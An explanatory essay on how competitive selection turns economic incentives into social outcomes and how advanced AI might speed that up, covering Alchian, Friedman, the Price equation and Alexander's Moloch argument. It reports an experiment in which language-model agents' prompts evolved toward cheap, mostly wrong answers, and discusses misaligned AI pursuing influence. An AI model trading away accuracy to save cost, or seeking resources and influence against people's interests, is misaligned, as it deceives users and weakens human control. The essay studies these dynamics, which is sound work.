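# How competitive selection makes economic incentives shape society, and how advanced AI changes its speed

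## From an incentive to an outcome

Competitive selection occurs when some firms, states or institutions survive, grow or are copied more than others, so that their traits become more common in a society. Biologists worked out the logic for plants and animals, and the economist Armen Alchian applied it to business in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Other writers have since used it to explain changes as large as the spread of farming. Some people expect artificial intelligence to speed up technical change, and think that competition would then remake societies faster too.

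An economic incentive is a difference in material reward between two courses of action open to a person, firm or state. If a mill can spin the same yarn for £4 instead of £5, its owner has a £1 incentive to switch. Such a difference can last for a long time without changing what people do, because cultures, governments and institutions have inertia. Mokyr, in *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, attributes some of this inertia to organised resistance. People whose assets lose value under a new technique fight it, usually outside the market, and some intellectuals join them on principle. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, attributes some of it to shared history, which gives people compatible expectations that let them coordinate without anyone in charge. A merchant who adopts better weights and measures on his own confuses his customers, even if the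 whole town would gain by changing together.

So an incentive needs a mechanism to produce an outcome. There are at least three, and they differ in how much anyone has to know for them to work.

### Foresight, imitation and selection

Suppose ten workshops in a town make identical clay pots and sell them for £10 each. Nine use a method that costs £9 a pot, and the tenth happens to use one that costs £8.

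Foresight means deliberately changing course because of a reward or danger seen in advance. One of the nine owners hears of the cheaper method, works out what a new kiln would cost, and switches. If all nine make this calculation, the whole town could change over within a season. But the calculation is hard, and Alchian built his paper on that difficulty. When the future is uncertain, each choice has a range of possible results, and the ranges overlap. One method might have a higher average profit than another but also a wider range of results, which makes it riskier. Alchian thought it was nonsense to ask which of the two "maximises profit". An owner can prefer one range to the other, but he can't know beforehand which method will earn more.

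Imitation means copying a rival's practice because the rival appears to succeed. An owner sees the tenth workshop put up a second building and copies what it does, perhaps even the colour of its glaze, without needing to know why the method works. Alchian suspected that many business conventions began this way, including customary markups and standard accounting ratios, which he described as "codified imitations of observed success". He also noticed that bad copying can produce new methods, since a workshop that gets the technique slightly wrong may stumble on something better, which others then copy. Imitation still requires an owner who notices a rival's success and wants a share of it.

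Selection is a change in a population that happens because some members survive, grow or are copied more than others, and their traits persist. Suppose the ten owners never change their methods or compare costs. Each puts his profit into expansion, and the capacity to make one more pot a year costs £20. The nine old workshops earn £1 a pot and grow by 5% a year, while the tenth earns £2 and grows by 10%. The tenth's share of the town's pots rises from 10% to about 18% in fifteen years, and at a constant price it would pass half after about 47. But the extra supply would probably push the price below £9 before then, and the nine would lose money on every pot and close. The average cost of a pot would have fallen although no workshop had cut its costs, and the surviving owner may credit his success to something other than his lower costs.

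Alchian gives a similar example. Wages rise, and every businessman surveyed says, perhaps truthfully, that he hasn't adjusted his workforce. The firms that already used less labour per unit of capital now have relatively lower costs and better odds of survival, so the average firm still shifts in the direction that economic theory predicts. In Alchian's words, "individual motivation and foresight, while sufficient, are not necessary". He also imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Before long, only the travellers on that road are still moving. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the pattern of traffic changes even though no driver has changed course.

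Selection differs from the other two routes in that nobody in the town has to understand the incentive, or even know that it exists. So asking people about their intentions is a poor test of whether selection is at work. A practice could spread through an industry even if every manager sincerely disliked it.

The three routes mix in practice, and Alchian never claimed that foresight was absent. Imitation is hard to classify because he treats it as the economic counterpart of genetic heredity, which would make it part of selection. Copying changes workshops without replacing any, so it involves no selection among workshops, but it does reproduce methods, and selection among methods favors those copied more often.

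Foresight can also guide selection, as when a farmer decides which dogs to breed. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on whether competition would make AI systems selfish, stresses that even a ruthless market may not favour selfishness if intelligent planners pick the survivors by traits they want, such as docility. But as Bagg (2017) argues in *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?*, the fact that people have foresight and intentions doesn't make the logic of selection irrelevant to culture.

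### What selection requires

The usual statement of that logic comes from the biologist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls it perhaps the most commonly cited summary there is. It has three conditions:

- **Variation.** Members of the population differ in their traits.
- **Differential propagation.** Members with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates. Lewontin's term is "differential fitness".
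- **Heredity.** Offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations.

*Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes a later wording by Lewontin that describes the three conditions as both necessary and sufficient. If any one of them is missing among the potters, the process stops. If all ten workshops use the same method, there are no differences to select between. If the methods cost the same, their shares may drift, but neither has an advantage. And if every workshop picks a new method at random each January, a workshop with low costs this year may have high costs the next, so growth doesn't accumulate for either method.

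Heredity needs a broader definition in an economy, since most firms don't have offspring. There it means that a trait persists in a unit over time or passes to copies and successors. The tenth workshop meets this condition just by carrying on as it always has. Lewontin's version allows the broader definition, because he specifies no mechanism of inheritance and says that cultural inheritance would do as well as genes.

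He also points out that the conditions don't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. Both strains grow, but the slower one becomes a smaller and smaller share of the total. Selection also continues among firms in a boom, even when the economy grows so quickly that none of them go bankrupt.

Survival alone is weak evidence of selection. Alchian borrows a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops as soon as both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if they left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so would still be playing after a thousand years. A company that has lasted a century may have been good at something, or it may just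 have been lucky. A claim of selection requires evidence that survival or growth depended on the trait.

Lewontin gives a second reason for caution. The conditions for selection apply to anything that varies, reproduces and inherits, from molecules to ecosystems. By 1970 biologists had produced plenty of theory about selection on things other than individual organisms, but he found almost no direct evidence of it. Although his finding is old and concerns biology, the same caution applies to states and institutions. They could evolve by selection in principle, but whether they do, and how strongly, must be checked separately for each population.

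Bagg also argues that a historian who finds that a custom spread for reasons unrelated to selection still has to explain why people took it up, whereas a biologist with the same result about an animal trait can call it random drift and stop. He concludes that in the vast majority of cases social scientists should go on doing what they already do, even if Darwinian logic does apply to society.

### Units, pressure and slack

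The unit of selection is whatever survives, grows or gets copied, such as a firm, a state, an institution, a practice or an AI system. The term has caused confusion in biology because it covers two roles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* distinguishes as the interactor and the replicator. The interactor, like a workshop, interacts with its environment as a whole and does well or badly as a whole. The replicator, like a method of firing pots, passes on its structure.

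The distinction matters because selection can favour something at one level and work against it at another. Lewontin describes a mould in which a mutant particle multiplies faster than the normal one in the shared cell fluid, but kills any mould that contains only the mutant kind. A sales practice could likewise spread within a company and ruin it if it won promotions for the managers who used it but drove away customers.

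Selection pressure is how strongly survival, growth or copying depends on a given trait. It depends on both the trait and the environment, as one of Lewontin's examples shows. Spiegelman and his colleagues grew RNA molecules in a test tube and found a mutant that resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary type every 4.1 minutes. Without it, both doubled every minute, so resistance made no difference. If the two types started in equal amounts and the raw materials lasted, the mutant would outnumber the ordinary type by more than a thousand to one after 41 minutes with the chemical.

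Slack, meaning resources beyond what survival requires, counteracts selection pressure by letting a unit keep a trait that hurts it in competition. A potter who owns his building and has some inherited money can sell at a loss for years. The essay *Studies On Slack* describes a thought experiment in which animals have no slack. Some of them carry shielding against rare solar flares, which raises the energy they need by 1%. In the long stretch between flares, the unshielded animals outcompete them completely, and the next flare kills nearly every animal. Even without slack, a disadvantageous trait can last for a while because selection hasn't had time to remove it. Bagg makes this point about traits whose environment has changed. It means that a wasteful institution that still exists doesn't refute the theory.

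### The argument about speed

The time selection has had to act is usually measured in years rather than in doublings of the economy or generations of technology, but the number of years per doubling or generation can change. Suppose a change in institutions takes three doublings of the economy. That is 75 years if the economy doubles every 25 years, but only six if it doubles every two.

Advanced AI means AI that can do almost all human work more cheaply or better than people can. This is very close to how Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, defines artificial general intelligence. The argument that such AI would let economic incentives reshape society much faster than they used to has five premises:

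1. Competition sorts organisations by their traits.
2. The traits it favours are largely those that economic incentives reward.
3. At past rates of growth and turnover, the sorting takes decades to centuries.
4. Faster technological progress, of the kind that advanced AI might bring, shortens that time.
5. Nothing stops the process first.

People may reject the argument for different reasons. Someone could accept that competition selects strongly among states but think it favors military strength or religious zeal, in which case faster selection would not bring society any closer to what economic incentives favor. Someone else could accept the whole historical account, including Assadi's claim that thousands of years of territorial competition spread farming across the world, but doubt that the number of doublings stays fixed when the doublings come faster. A third person might accept the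 whole mechanism but expect a government or a treaty to halt it.

If all five premises held, inertia would protect societies much less than it has. A society can disregard an incentive for a lifetime when selection takes several lifetimes to act on it. With elections every four years, voters would have about eighteen chances to notice and object to the 75-year change in the example above, but only one or two in the six-year version. This could happen without anyone wanting it, and the people running the surviving firms and states might well regret it.

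The outcome for society would depend on what the incentives favored. One worry, called the intelligence curse, is that states and companies with little need for human workers would have little reason to look after them. Assadi uses the broader term "evolutionary future" for any future, not necessarily a bad one, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen.

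## How selection produces results that nobody aimed at

The first premise of the argument about speed is that competition sorts organisations by their traits. Alchian's example of the travellers on the road with petrol shows that this takes little planning. He also describes a plant that comes to grow mostly on the sunny side of a building because the leaves that happen to get more light grow faster. In his terms, the surroundings "adopted" the plant, though someone who sees only the result may think that the plant adapted itself to them.

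In business, realised profit determines which firms survive. Alchian argues that a firm needs only a positive profit, rather than the largest possible one. It succeeds by doing better than its actual rivals, "even if all the competitors loaf".

So the result depends on what people have tried. According to Alchian, how common a behaviour becomes depends on the chance that someone tries it and the chance that it survives once tried. Suppose there is a way to make a pot for £6 that none of the ten potters has thought of. Competition can bring the town's costs down to £8, the level of its cheapest workshop, but they will stay there until somebody discovers the better method.

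Alchian doubted that a single owner could reliably find the best method by trial and error. He compared such an owner to a short-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. It can crawl to the top of the rock it is on, but it might have to climb down first to reach the top of the mound. Conditions also change, so an owner whose profits rise can't tell whether his new method or the new conditions raised them. He learns little beyond whether he is still in business. An economy does better at finding good methods than a single owner only because many firms try different things at once.

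### From survivors to maximisers

Economists have drawn opposite lessons from Alchian's paper. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of Alchian's early career, evolutionary economists admire his paper for reviving their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of the assumption that firms maximise profit.

Milton Friedman made that defence explicit in 1953. He allowed that a firm's behaviour might come from habit, chance or anything else. But if it happens to match what a well-informed profit maximiser would do, the firm prospers and gains resources to expand, and if it doesn't, the firm tends to lose resources. Economists may therefore analyse firms "as if" they maximised profit, even if nobody inside them does. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, treats this as the extreme form of the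 selection argument, since Alchian claimed only that the survivors would be better than their rivals. In the potters' town, an economist following Friedman would predict pots at £6, while one following Alchian would predict only pots at £8.

Sidney Winter examined Friedman's argument in his Yale dissertation, which appeared as *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), he recalls building simple formal models of an industry under selection and finding that Friedman's conclusion depended on several unstated assumptions. Hodgson's *Optimisation and Evolution* (1994) describes Winter's critique as an attempt to identify the circumstances in which selection would favour maximisers.

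Friedman's argument depends on profit turning into growth. If the pottery owner with the £8 method spends all his profit on himself while the nine higher-cost workshops keep growing by 5% a year, his share of the trade shrinks. The argument also depends on a firm keeping its advantage as it grows. A method that is cheap for making a hundred pots a week may be too expensive for making a thousand, in which case success at the small size is weak evidence about costs at the large one.

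*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which a firm's performance is the sum of its skill and its luck. If luck carries over from one period to the next and is occasionally extreme, the best performers over time are increasingly the luckiest firms, and selection can work against the most skilled ones. Size can have a similar effect. In a theory that Barnett published in 1997, small organisations have to be strong to survive, but institutional protection lets many weak large ones survive even though competition is quite severe.

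The "as if" assumption can still be a good one. Friedman compared it to treating a falling body as if it fell in a vacuum, which gives good answers for a cannonball. Winter replies that a rule of thumb can serve an engineer well in one setting and still be a poor theory in general. He thinks a good theory of the firm would show when profit maximisation is a reasonable working assumption.

*Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant* (Winter, 1971) compares a selection model of a competitive industry with the orthodox analysis, then turns to Schumpeterian competition, in which firms compete by innovating. ("Satisficing" means settling for a result that is good enough.) Innovation complicates Friedman's argument, which concerns where an industry ends up if selection has time to finish. If someone invents a better kiln every few years, one round of selection among potters may never finish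 before the next begins.

So premise 1 is easier to defend in Alchian's version, in which competition can shift a population towards whichever of the available traits are associated with survival and growth. The case for Friedman's stronger claim, that competition produces the best possible behaviour, is much weaker, and the argument about speed doesn't depend on it.

### What firms inherit

Selection among firms also needs heredity. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Winter and Nelson (1982) located it in routines, which are patterns of behaviour that a firm repeats, such as its way of setting prices or scheduling its machines. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) credit the book with applying the Darwinian concepts of variation, replication and selection to the evolution of firms.

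The idea joined two lines of work. Winter's early models described a whole industry, but he chose the firms' rules mainly to make the analysis easier. Meanwhile Richard Cyert, James March and Herbert Simon, at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, were studying firms from the inside. They found that large companies set their inputs, output and prices through standard operating procedures and local negotiation, rather than by working out the best combination case by case. Winter saw that he could put firms like these into a model of an industry and let competition act on their procedures.

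Winter (2004), in *Toward a Neo-Schumpeterian Theory of the Firm*, a paper he first circulated in 1968, argues that firms may not switch to a better procedure when they see one because they don't know how to carry it out. Textbook theory describes a technique by its inputs and outputs, which is like describing a cake by its ingredients. Someone can own all the ingredients and still be unable to bake, and a cook who can serve cake and ice cream doesn't necessarily know how to make baked Alaska.

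In a large firm the recipe is also spread over many people, each of whom responds to signals from the others by doing something he already knows how to do. A manager who orders the firm to follow an existing production plan gets roughly what he expects. If he instead asks the director of research whether advances in low-temperature physics could make ice lollies cheaper, he can't predict what he will get, or when. Most techniques lie between these extremes, and a firm mostly keeps doing what it knows well.

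Winter distinguishes the routine that people actually follow from the "nominal" one in the manual. A rival who imitates a firm by following its manual may miss the part of the routine that made money, if nobody wrote that part down.

Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss objected in 2005 that talk of routines leaves out people by attributing to organisations what only individuals can do. Winter answers that the 1982 book did sketch how routines rest on individuals' habits and skills, and he thinks later psychology has supported the sketch. Actions that people repeat often and consistently become automatic, even if somebody planned them carefully at first. He also cites an experiment by Cohen and Bacdayan, published in 1994, that linked organisational routines to procedural memory, which holds skills. This seems a fair but incomplete answer, and Winter himself says that the account of individuals needs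 more work.

Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, likens routines to genes but notes that they operate within rules that people deliberately designed. Knowledge also passes between organisations, not just from one generation to the next. Heredity is therefore looser among firms than in biology. A new director can quickly abolish a routine that took ten years to form, although the staff may need another ten to learn to do something else equally well.

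### The arithmetic of sorting

Two equations describe how selection changes a population. The simpler one concerns two types that never change. Suppose one type of firm makes up a share x of an industry and grows at a rate g₁, while the rest grow at g₂. The industry as a whole grows at the average of the two rates, x g₁ + (1 − x) g₂. The first type gains share to the extent that it outgrows this average, and a little algebra puts the excess at (1 − x)(g₁ − g₂). Write s for the growth advantage, g₁ − g₂, and multiply by the share x that is doing the growing. The result is the replicator equation for two types:

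dx/dt = s x(1 − x)

The left side is the speed at which the favoured type's share, x, changes. On the right, s is how much faster that type grows than its rival. The factor x appears because a type can grow only from the base it already has, and 1 − x appears because it can gain only the share its rival still holds.

With an advantage of 4 percentage points a year, a type that holds 1% of an industry gains about 0.04 points of share in a year. It gains a full point a year when it holds 50%, and about 0.04 points again when it holds 99%. Selection is therefore hard to see when it begins, even if the advantage s never changes. Solving the equation for time gives the number of years a type needs to take over.

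In practice s can depend on x. A type may do badly while rare and well once common, as with the merchant's better weights and measures. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* cites simulations by Carroll and Harrison in which a stronger strategy often failed to displace a weaker one that had become established early. The equation still holds at each moment, but s may be negative while the better type is rare, which keeps it from becoming common.

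The replicator equation also leaves out learning, since each firm keeps its type for ever. The Price equation, named after George Price, puts it back:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the amount of some trait that a unit has, such as a firm's productivity, and w is the factor by which the unit grows over the period, so a firm that grows by 6% has w = 1.06. A bar means an average over the population, weighted by each unit's starting size, and Δ means a change. So Δz̄ is the change in the average level of the trait, which the equation explains, and w̄ is the average growth factor.

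The first term on the right, the covariance of w and z, measures sorting between units. For each unit, it multiplies the difference between the unit's growth and average growth by the difference between its trait and the average trait, then averages the products. It is positive if units with more of the trait grow faster. The second term measures change within units, including change from learning, imitation and decay. It is the average change in each unit's trait, weighted by the unit's growth.

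If two firms have 100 workers each, and a worker produces 1.0 units an hour in the first and 1.2 in the second, the average is 1.1. Over a year, the first firm's workforce grows by 2% and the second's by 6%, and neither firm changes how it works. Now 102 workers produce 1.0 units an hour and 106 produce 1.2, so the average rises by about 0.0019, to about 1.102. The Price equation gives the same increase. Each firm's growth factor differs from the mean of 1.04 by 0.02, and its productivity differs from the mean of 1.1 by 0.1. The more productive firm also grows faster, so the covariance is positive, at 0.002, and dividing it by 1.04 gives about 0.0019.

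If each firm also improves by 0.01 during the year, perhaps because the workers get used to a new machine, the average rises by another 0.01, about five times as much as sorting added. For sorting to match that, the second firm would have to grow by almost 25% a year instead of 6%. If each firm instead got worse by 0.002, the average would barely move, even though the better firm would still be gaining on the other as fast as before.

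These numbers are invented, and the balance between the two terms among real firms has to be measured. But the example shows that competition can steadily sort firms while most of the change in an industry comes from something else, so a rise in average productivity is not by itself evidence of selection.

The second term can also include selection. Harré writes the Price equation with several levels, where the change inside a group comes from competition among its members. The sales practice that wins promotions but loses customers would spread overall only if its gains within firms outweighed its losses as the firms that use it shrink.

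The Price equation is an accounting identity. As Harré points out, it is based on covariances and requires no assumptions about causes. If the second firm had grown faster only because its owner inherited money, the covariance between growth and productivity would be the same.

### Traits that come along with others

Because the covariance doesn't depend on causes, selection can also spread traits that no incentive rewards. Suppose customers buy on price alone, and the more productive of the two firms keeps its costs down by running a very small office, which takes ten days to answer a customer's letter. The other firm takes two days. The average wait, weighted by firm size, rises from 6 days to about 6.08 in a year. Nobody rewarded slow replies, and the owner of the growing firm might not want them.

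Biologists call two traits correlated when they change together under selection because they share a cause. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* mentions the argument that disadvantageous traits can "hitchhike" alongside favoured ones and become more common.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment that produced this effect. The market had twenty agents, all running on the same large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and earned 100 units of currency for submitting any answer, right or wrong.

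One version of the market fined an agent 500 units for a wrong answer. The other had no fines but charged an agent one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. Agents began with 1,000 units and went bankrupt if their balance fell below zero. Three wrong answers in a row would bankrupt a new agent in the first market. In the second, an agent that used the initial average of 309 tokens would go bankrupt in its fifth round.

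To replace each bankrupt agent, the experimenters' program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the same model rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation". The prompt served as a routine, since it differed from agent to agent, stayed with each agent, and was copied imperfectly. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts had information about how the market paid, and the agents couldn't have learned it because they had no memory and got no feedback.

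Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times, along with a neutral condition. The averages were as follows.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per task, first and last round | Founding agents with descendants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 | 5.1 of 20 |
| Charge for tokens | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 | 1.3 of 20 |
| Neutral | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 | 6.7 of 20 |

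The fall from 37% to 10% is surprising because nothing in the second market penalised a correct answer. But the model needs to write out its working to get such sums right, and that uses tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of r = 0.82, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was similar within each condition, including the neutral one, so the link came from the model and not from selection. Agents whose prompts encouraged careful working went bankrupt sooner under the token charge, which left fewer accurate agents in the population. One surviving prompt began "You are a silent calculator", while prompts in the other market had acquired phrases like "Double-check your calculations".

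A model that rewrites prompts may tend to change them in particular ways, which could change the population even without market selection. The neutral condition controlled for this by removing selection while keeping variation and heredity. There were no payments or bankruptcies. Each round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents.

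Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was not significant after a correction for the paper's twelve statistical tests (p = 0.117, compared with 0.039 before). With only ten runs, though, the lack of significance is weak evidence that there was no real effect, and Pilgrim and colleagues don't rule out that rewriting tends to make prompts more elaborate.

It is therefore better to compare the markets with the neutral condition than with their own first rounds. Selection then explains less of the success in the first market, where accuracy ended 27 points above neutral, and more of the failure in the second, where accuracy ended 57 points below. Both gaps were statistically significant, as was the lower token use under the token charge. The higher token use in the market with fines was not significant. The comparison is only rough for the market with fines, because fewer than one agent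 a round went bankrupt there. Its prompts had therefore been rewritten fewer times than the neutral ones, which gave any bias in the rewriting less chance to build up.

The experiment shows that selection is enough to produce a result that no participant aimed at or could have foreseen. It can't show how often the right conditions occur, because the experimenters created them. They decided that failures would disappear and successes would be copied, and they used a pilot to tune the rewriting instruction, the number of agents and the number of rounds. They tested only one model and one kind of problem, and the 25 rounds don't correspond to any number of years. Researchers still dispute whether AI systems will evolve like this outside a laboratory.

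The market also had no customers. An arithmetic service that is right one time in ten would probably lose its buyers within a day, and buyers who check answers reward accuracy whether or not the rules mention it. Pilgrim and colleagues reply that in some kinds of work people can't verify the results, or don't bother to. They suggest a follow-up in which the market prices both traits. In the token market, the average agent was still losing about 60 units a round at the end, because it used 160 tokens a task and was paid 100 units. The population stayed at twenty only because the program kept refilling it, whereas a real industry would shrink if its average firm lost money.

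## What competition favours

Premise 2 of the argument about speed is that competition largely favours the traits that economic incentives reward. In the potters' town, the workshop with lower costs earned more and grew faster, and its customers would eventually have paid less. But growth, profit, efficiency and welfare don't always move together, and selection acts only on growth and survival. Profit is what an owner has left after paying costs. Productive efficiency means making a given output from as few resources as possible. Human welfare is how well people's lives go, including the lives of people who don't buy pots.

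### Growth, profit, efficiency and welfare

The owner with the £8 method is the most efficient potter in town, but if he spends all his profit on a large house while the others keep expanding, his share of the trade falls from 10% to about 5% in fifteen years.

Another potter spends £11 on each pot and sells it for £10. His rich uncle, who likes pottery, gives him £3 a pot. That covers the loss and leaves £2 for new capacity, so he grows by 10% a year, as fast as the £8 workshop did when its owner reinvested everything. He grows without being profitable or efficient. A government or a patient investor can subsidise a business in the same way for a long time.

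The uncle's money is a material reward, so someone could call it an incentive too. But if premise 2 covers rewards of that kind, it implies that people will flatter their uncles more, and it no longer implies that pots will get cheaper.

A monopolist can profit without being efficient. Suppose the king gives one workshop the sole right to sell pots. Nobody can undercut the owner, so he keeps using the £9 method and charges £14. He earns £5 a pot, more than any of the ten workshops earned while they competed. A customer who would have paid £12 goes without, although the pot would have cost only £9 to make.

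Finally, suppose a potter finds a glaze that cuts his costs to £7 a pot but poisons the river, which costs the farmers downstream £3 for every pot he makes. He earns £3 a pot and grows by 15% a year, faster than anyone else. By his own accounts he is the most efficient potter in town, but if the farmers' losses are included, each pot costs £10, more than at the workshops he is replacing.

The polluter is consistent with premise 2, because selection follows the incentive he faces. The result is bad because the incentive is bad. If the council charged him £3 a pot for the damage, his business would break even and stop growing. The man with the large house and the man with the rich uncle are better counterexamples, because the growth of their businesses doesn't follow what customers pay for.

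Even without the pollution and the monopoly, efficiency would not be the same as welfare, because markets respond to demand in proportion to the money behind it. If the potters' customers lost their incomes, the most efficient workshops would make whatever people with money wanted, and the town could be very productive while many of its people had no pots.

### Who ends up with the wealth

Economists have studied the gap between good decisions and growth most precisely in models of financial markets. In these models, the units are investors, their traits are their beliefs and habits, and what grows is their wealth. Friedman's argument about firms, applied to these markets, implies that investors who forecast badly should lose money to those who forecast well, until the good forecasters hold nearly all the wealth and set the prices.

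Saving complicates this even when nobody forecasts badly. Suppose two investors start with £100,000 each and both earn 5% a year. One saves four-fifths of her return, so her wealth grows by 4% a year. The other saves one-fifth, so his grows by 1%. She owns about 81% of their combined wealth after fifty years and about 95% after a hundred, although she is no better at investing than he is. He spends more than she does for the first 47 years, starting with £4,000 in the first year to her £1,000.

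*Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), by Lawrence Blume and David Easley, models investors who each have a fixed saving rate and a fixed rule for dividing up their bets. One of several events happens each period, and investors bet on which it will be by buying assets that pay out only if a particular event occurs. If everyone saves the same fraction, wealth ends up with whoever divides their bets in proportion to the true probabilities. An investor who knows those probabilities but strongly dislikes risk may divide their bets differently, and can lose out to someone with mistaken beliefs whose bets happen to be closer to the true probabilities.

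In *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), Alvaro Sandroni let the investors plan for the long run and choose how much to save. With this change, if investors are equally patient, those with accurate beliefs take the wealth from those with inaccurate beliefs, whatever their attitudes to risk.

Suppose the chance of a wet year is 50%. Ada believes it is 50% and Ben believes it is 60%. Both split their savings between bets on wet and dry years in proportion to their beliefs, and both save the same fraction of their wealth. In a wet year Ben's wealth rises by 20% relative to Ada's, because he had 60% of his savings on rain and she had 50%. In a dry year it falls by 20%. One year of each leaves him with 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of his earlier relative wealth. His wealth relative to hers therefore falls by about 2% a year on average and halves about every 34 years.

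Now suppose that Ben is more patient than Ada. He keeps 98% of his wealth each year and spends the rest, while she keeps 95%. This difference raises his wealth relative to hers by about 3% a year, which more than offsets his losses from bad forecasts. In the long run Ben owns almost everything, even though he is still wrong about the rain.

Blume and Easley gave the general rule in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006). Each investor has a survival index:

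κ = ln β − I

Here β is the investor's discount factor, the weight he gives to consumption next year relative to consumption now. I measures the error in his beliefs. It is the average, weighted by the true probabilities, of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the probability he believed, and it is zero if his beliefs are right. Ada's index is ln 0.95 − 0 = −0.051, and Ben's is ln 0.98 − 0.020 = −0.041. The investor with the highest index survives, and the share of anyone with a lower one shrinks towards zero.

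This rule requires complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible future event. Such trade lets accurate investors profit from other people's errors. Ben in effect trades Ada his consumption in futures with ordinary weather for a lot of consumption in futures with much more rain than usual.

If some of those markets don't exist, the result can reverse. Suppose investors can buy only one asset, which returns 5%, and one of them wrongly expects 8%. If that expectation makes her save more, her mistake makes her richer, and an investor who knows the true return has no way to bet against it. Blume and Easley constructed examples like this in which the investor with correct beliefs loses nearly everything.

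The models assume that investors live for ever, so no heir can squander a fortune, and they leave out taxes and newcomers with fresh money or ideas. The 2006 rule also assumes that total resources stay within fixed bounds. In a growing economy, a person who expects to be much richer later and dislikes large swings in his standard of living has a reason to save less now, so attitudes to risk and to uneven consumption affect survival again.

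Still, they show how much premise 2 depends on what people do with their rewards. Competition favours those who gain resources and use them to gain more. It favours good forecasting and low costs to the extent that these help, and it favours thrift directly. None of this requires the market to fail. In the complete-markets model, one investor ends up with almost nothing, yet the outcome is efficient in the economist's sense because no rearrangement would make any investor better off, by his own beliefs, without making another worse off.

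The same reasoning applies to firms that retain their earnings, though how closely profit and survival are linked among real firms is an empirical question. Similarly, a state can grow stronger while its subjects' lives get worse.

### Alexander's argument that competition destroys values

If competition favours whatever produces more resources, it may remove things that people care about but that produce nothing. Scott Alexander made this case in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay named after a god to whom people sacrificed children. Its central passage, which *Notes From Moloch* reproduces, describes a competition for some quantity X in which competitors get the chance to give up another value for more X. Those who do so prosper, and the others disappear. Eventually everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but the value is gone, and the process repeats until nothing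 is left to trade.

One of Alexander's examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. A filter that costs $300 a month stops a farm's waste. If all the owners install one, each earns $700. But an owner who then switches his off earns $999, while the rest earn $699. If every owner does the same, they all earn nothing again.

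Alexander gives four reasons why competition hasn't already destroyed everything people value. Competitors often have spare resources. Physical limits restrict what they can sacrifice, since an owner who starves his workers gets no work out of them. Competitors often have to supply what people want, as firms do for their customers. People also coordinate, through governments or otherwise. He expects technology to erode all of these protections except coordination.

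The essay *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are completely selfish, and that making them 95% selfish would avoid much of the trouble. Whether it would depends on how much a person gains and how much others lose. In the lake example, an owner who switches off his filter gains $299 a month and costs the other 999 owners $999 between them. If he gives their losses a twentieth of the weight of his own, he counts them as about $50 and still switches it off. With 10,000 farms on the lake, he would count them as about $500 and leave it on.

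Repeated dealings help more. If the other owners would respond to a cheat by switching off their own filters, he would gain $299 for one month and then lose $700 every month after that. But they would have to notice the cheating and be willing to ruin themselves to punish him. Otherwise selection works against the honest owners, because the cheat has an extra $299 a month to buy more farms.

Alexander's argument is strongest where upholding a value uses up resources, rivals can compete without it, and nobody can enforce an agreement to keep it. The token market of Pilgrim and colleagues met these conditions, because accuracy used up tokens and no customer insisted on it. The argument is weaker where upholding the value brings in at least as much as it uses up, or where people have a little surplus to spend on it.

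### Could good people copy the winning strategy?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks arguments like Alexander's combine two problems. In a 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, he distinguishes between traps that every competitor would like to escape and contests in which good values are a handicap. The lake is a trap because every owner prefers $700 to nothing, so they all have a reason to sign an enforceable agreement. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will make such agreements easier, but they don't help against a rival who likes the bad outcome.

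His example of such a rival is a "locust", an agent that wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible for no further purpose. If it reached a galaxy, it might be able to burn all of it to travel 1% faster to the next. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for another reason, even to make paperclips, would refuse to do this. The locust would do it and get ahead, and no one could offer it a deal to stop, because it wants to burn galaxies.

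The usual reply is that good agents can copy whatever works. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applies this idea to AI. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with goals unlike ours could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that gives them about as much "flexible influence", meaning power they can later use for whatever they like. The name comes from a proof about certain games in which the first player can always use the second player's strategy. On this view, agents with different values should behave identically for centuries and differ only in how they finally use the influence they have gained.

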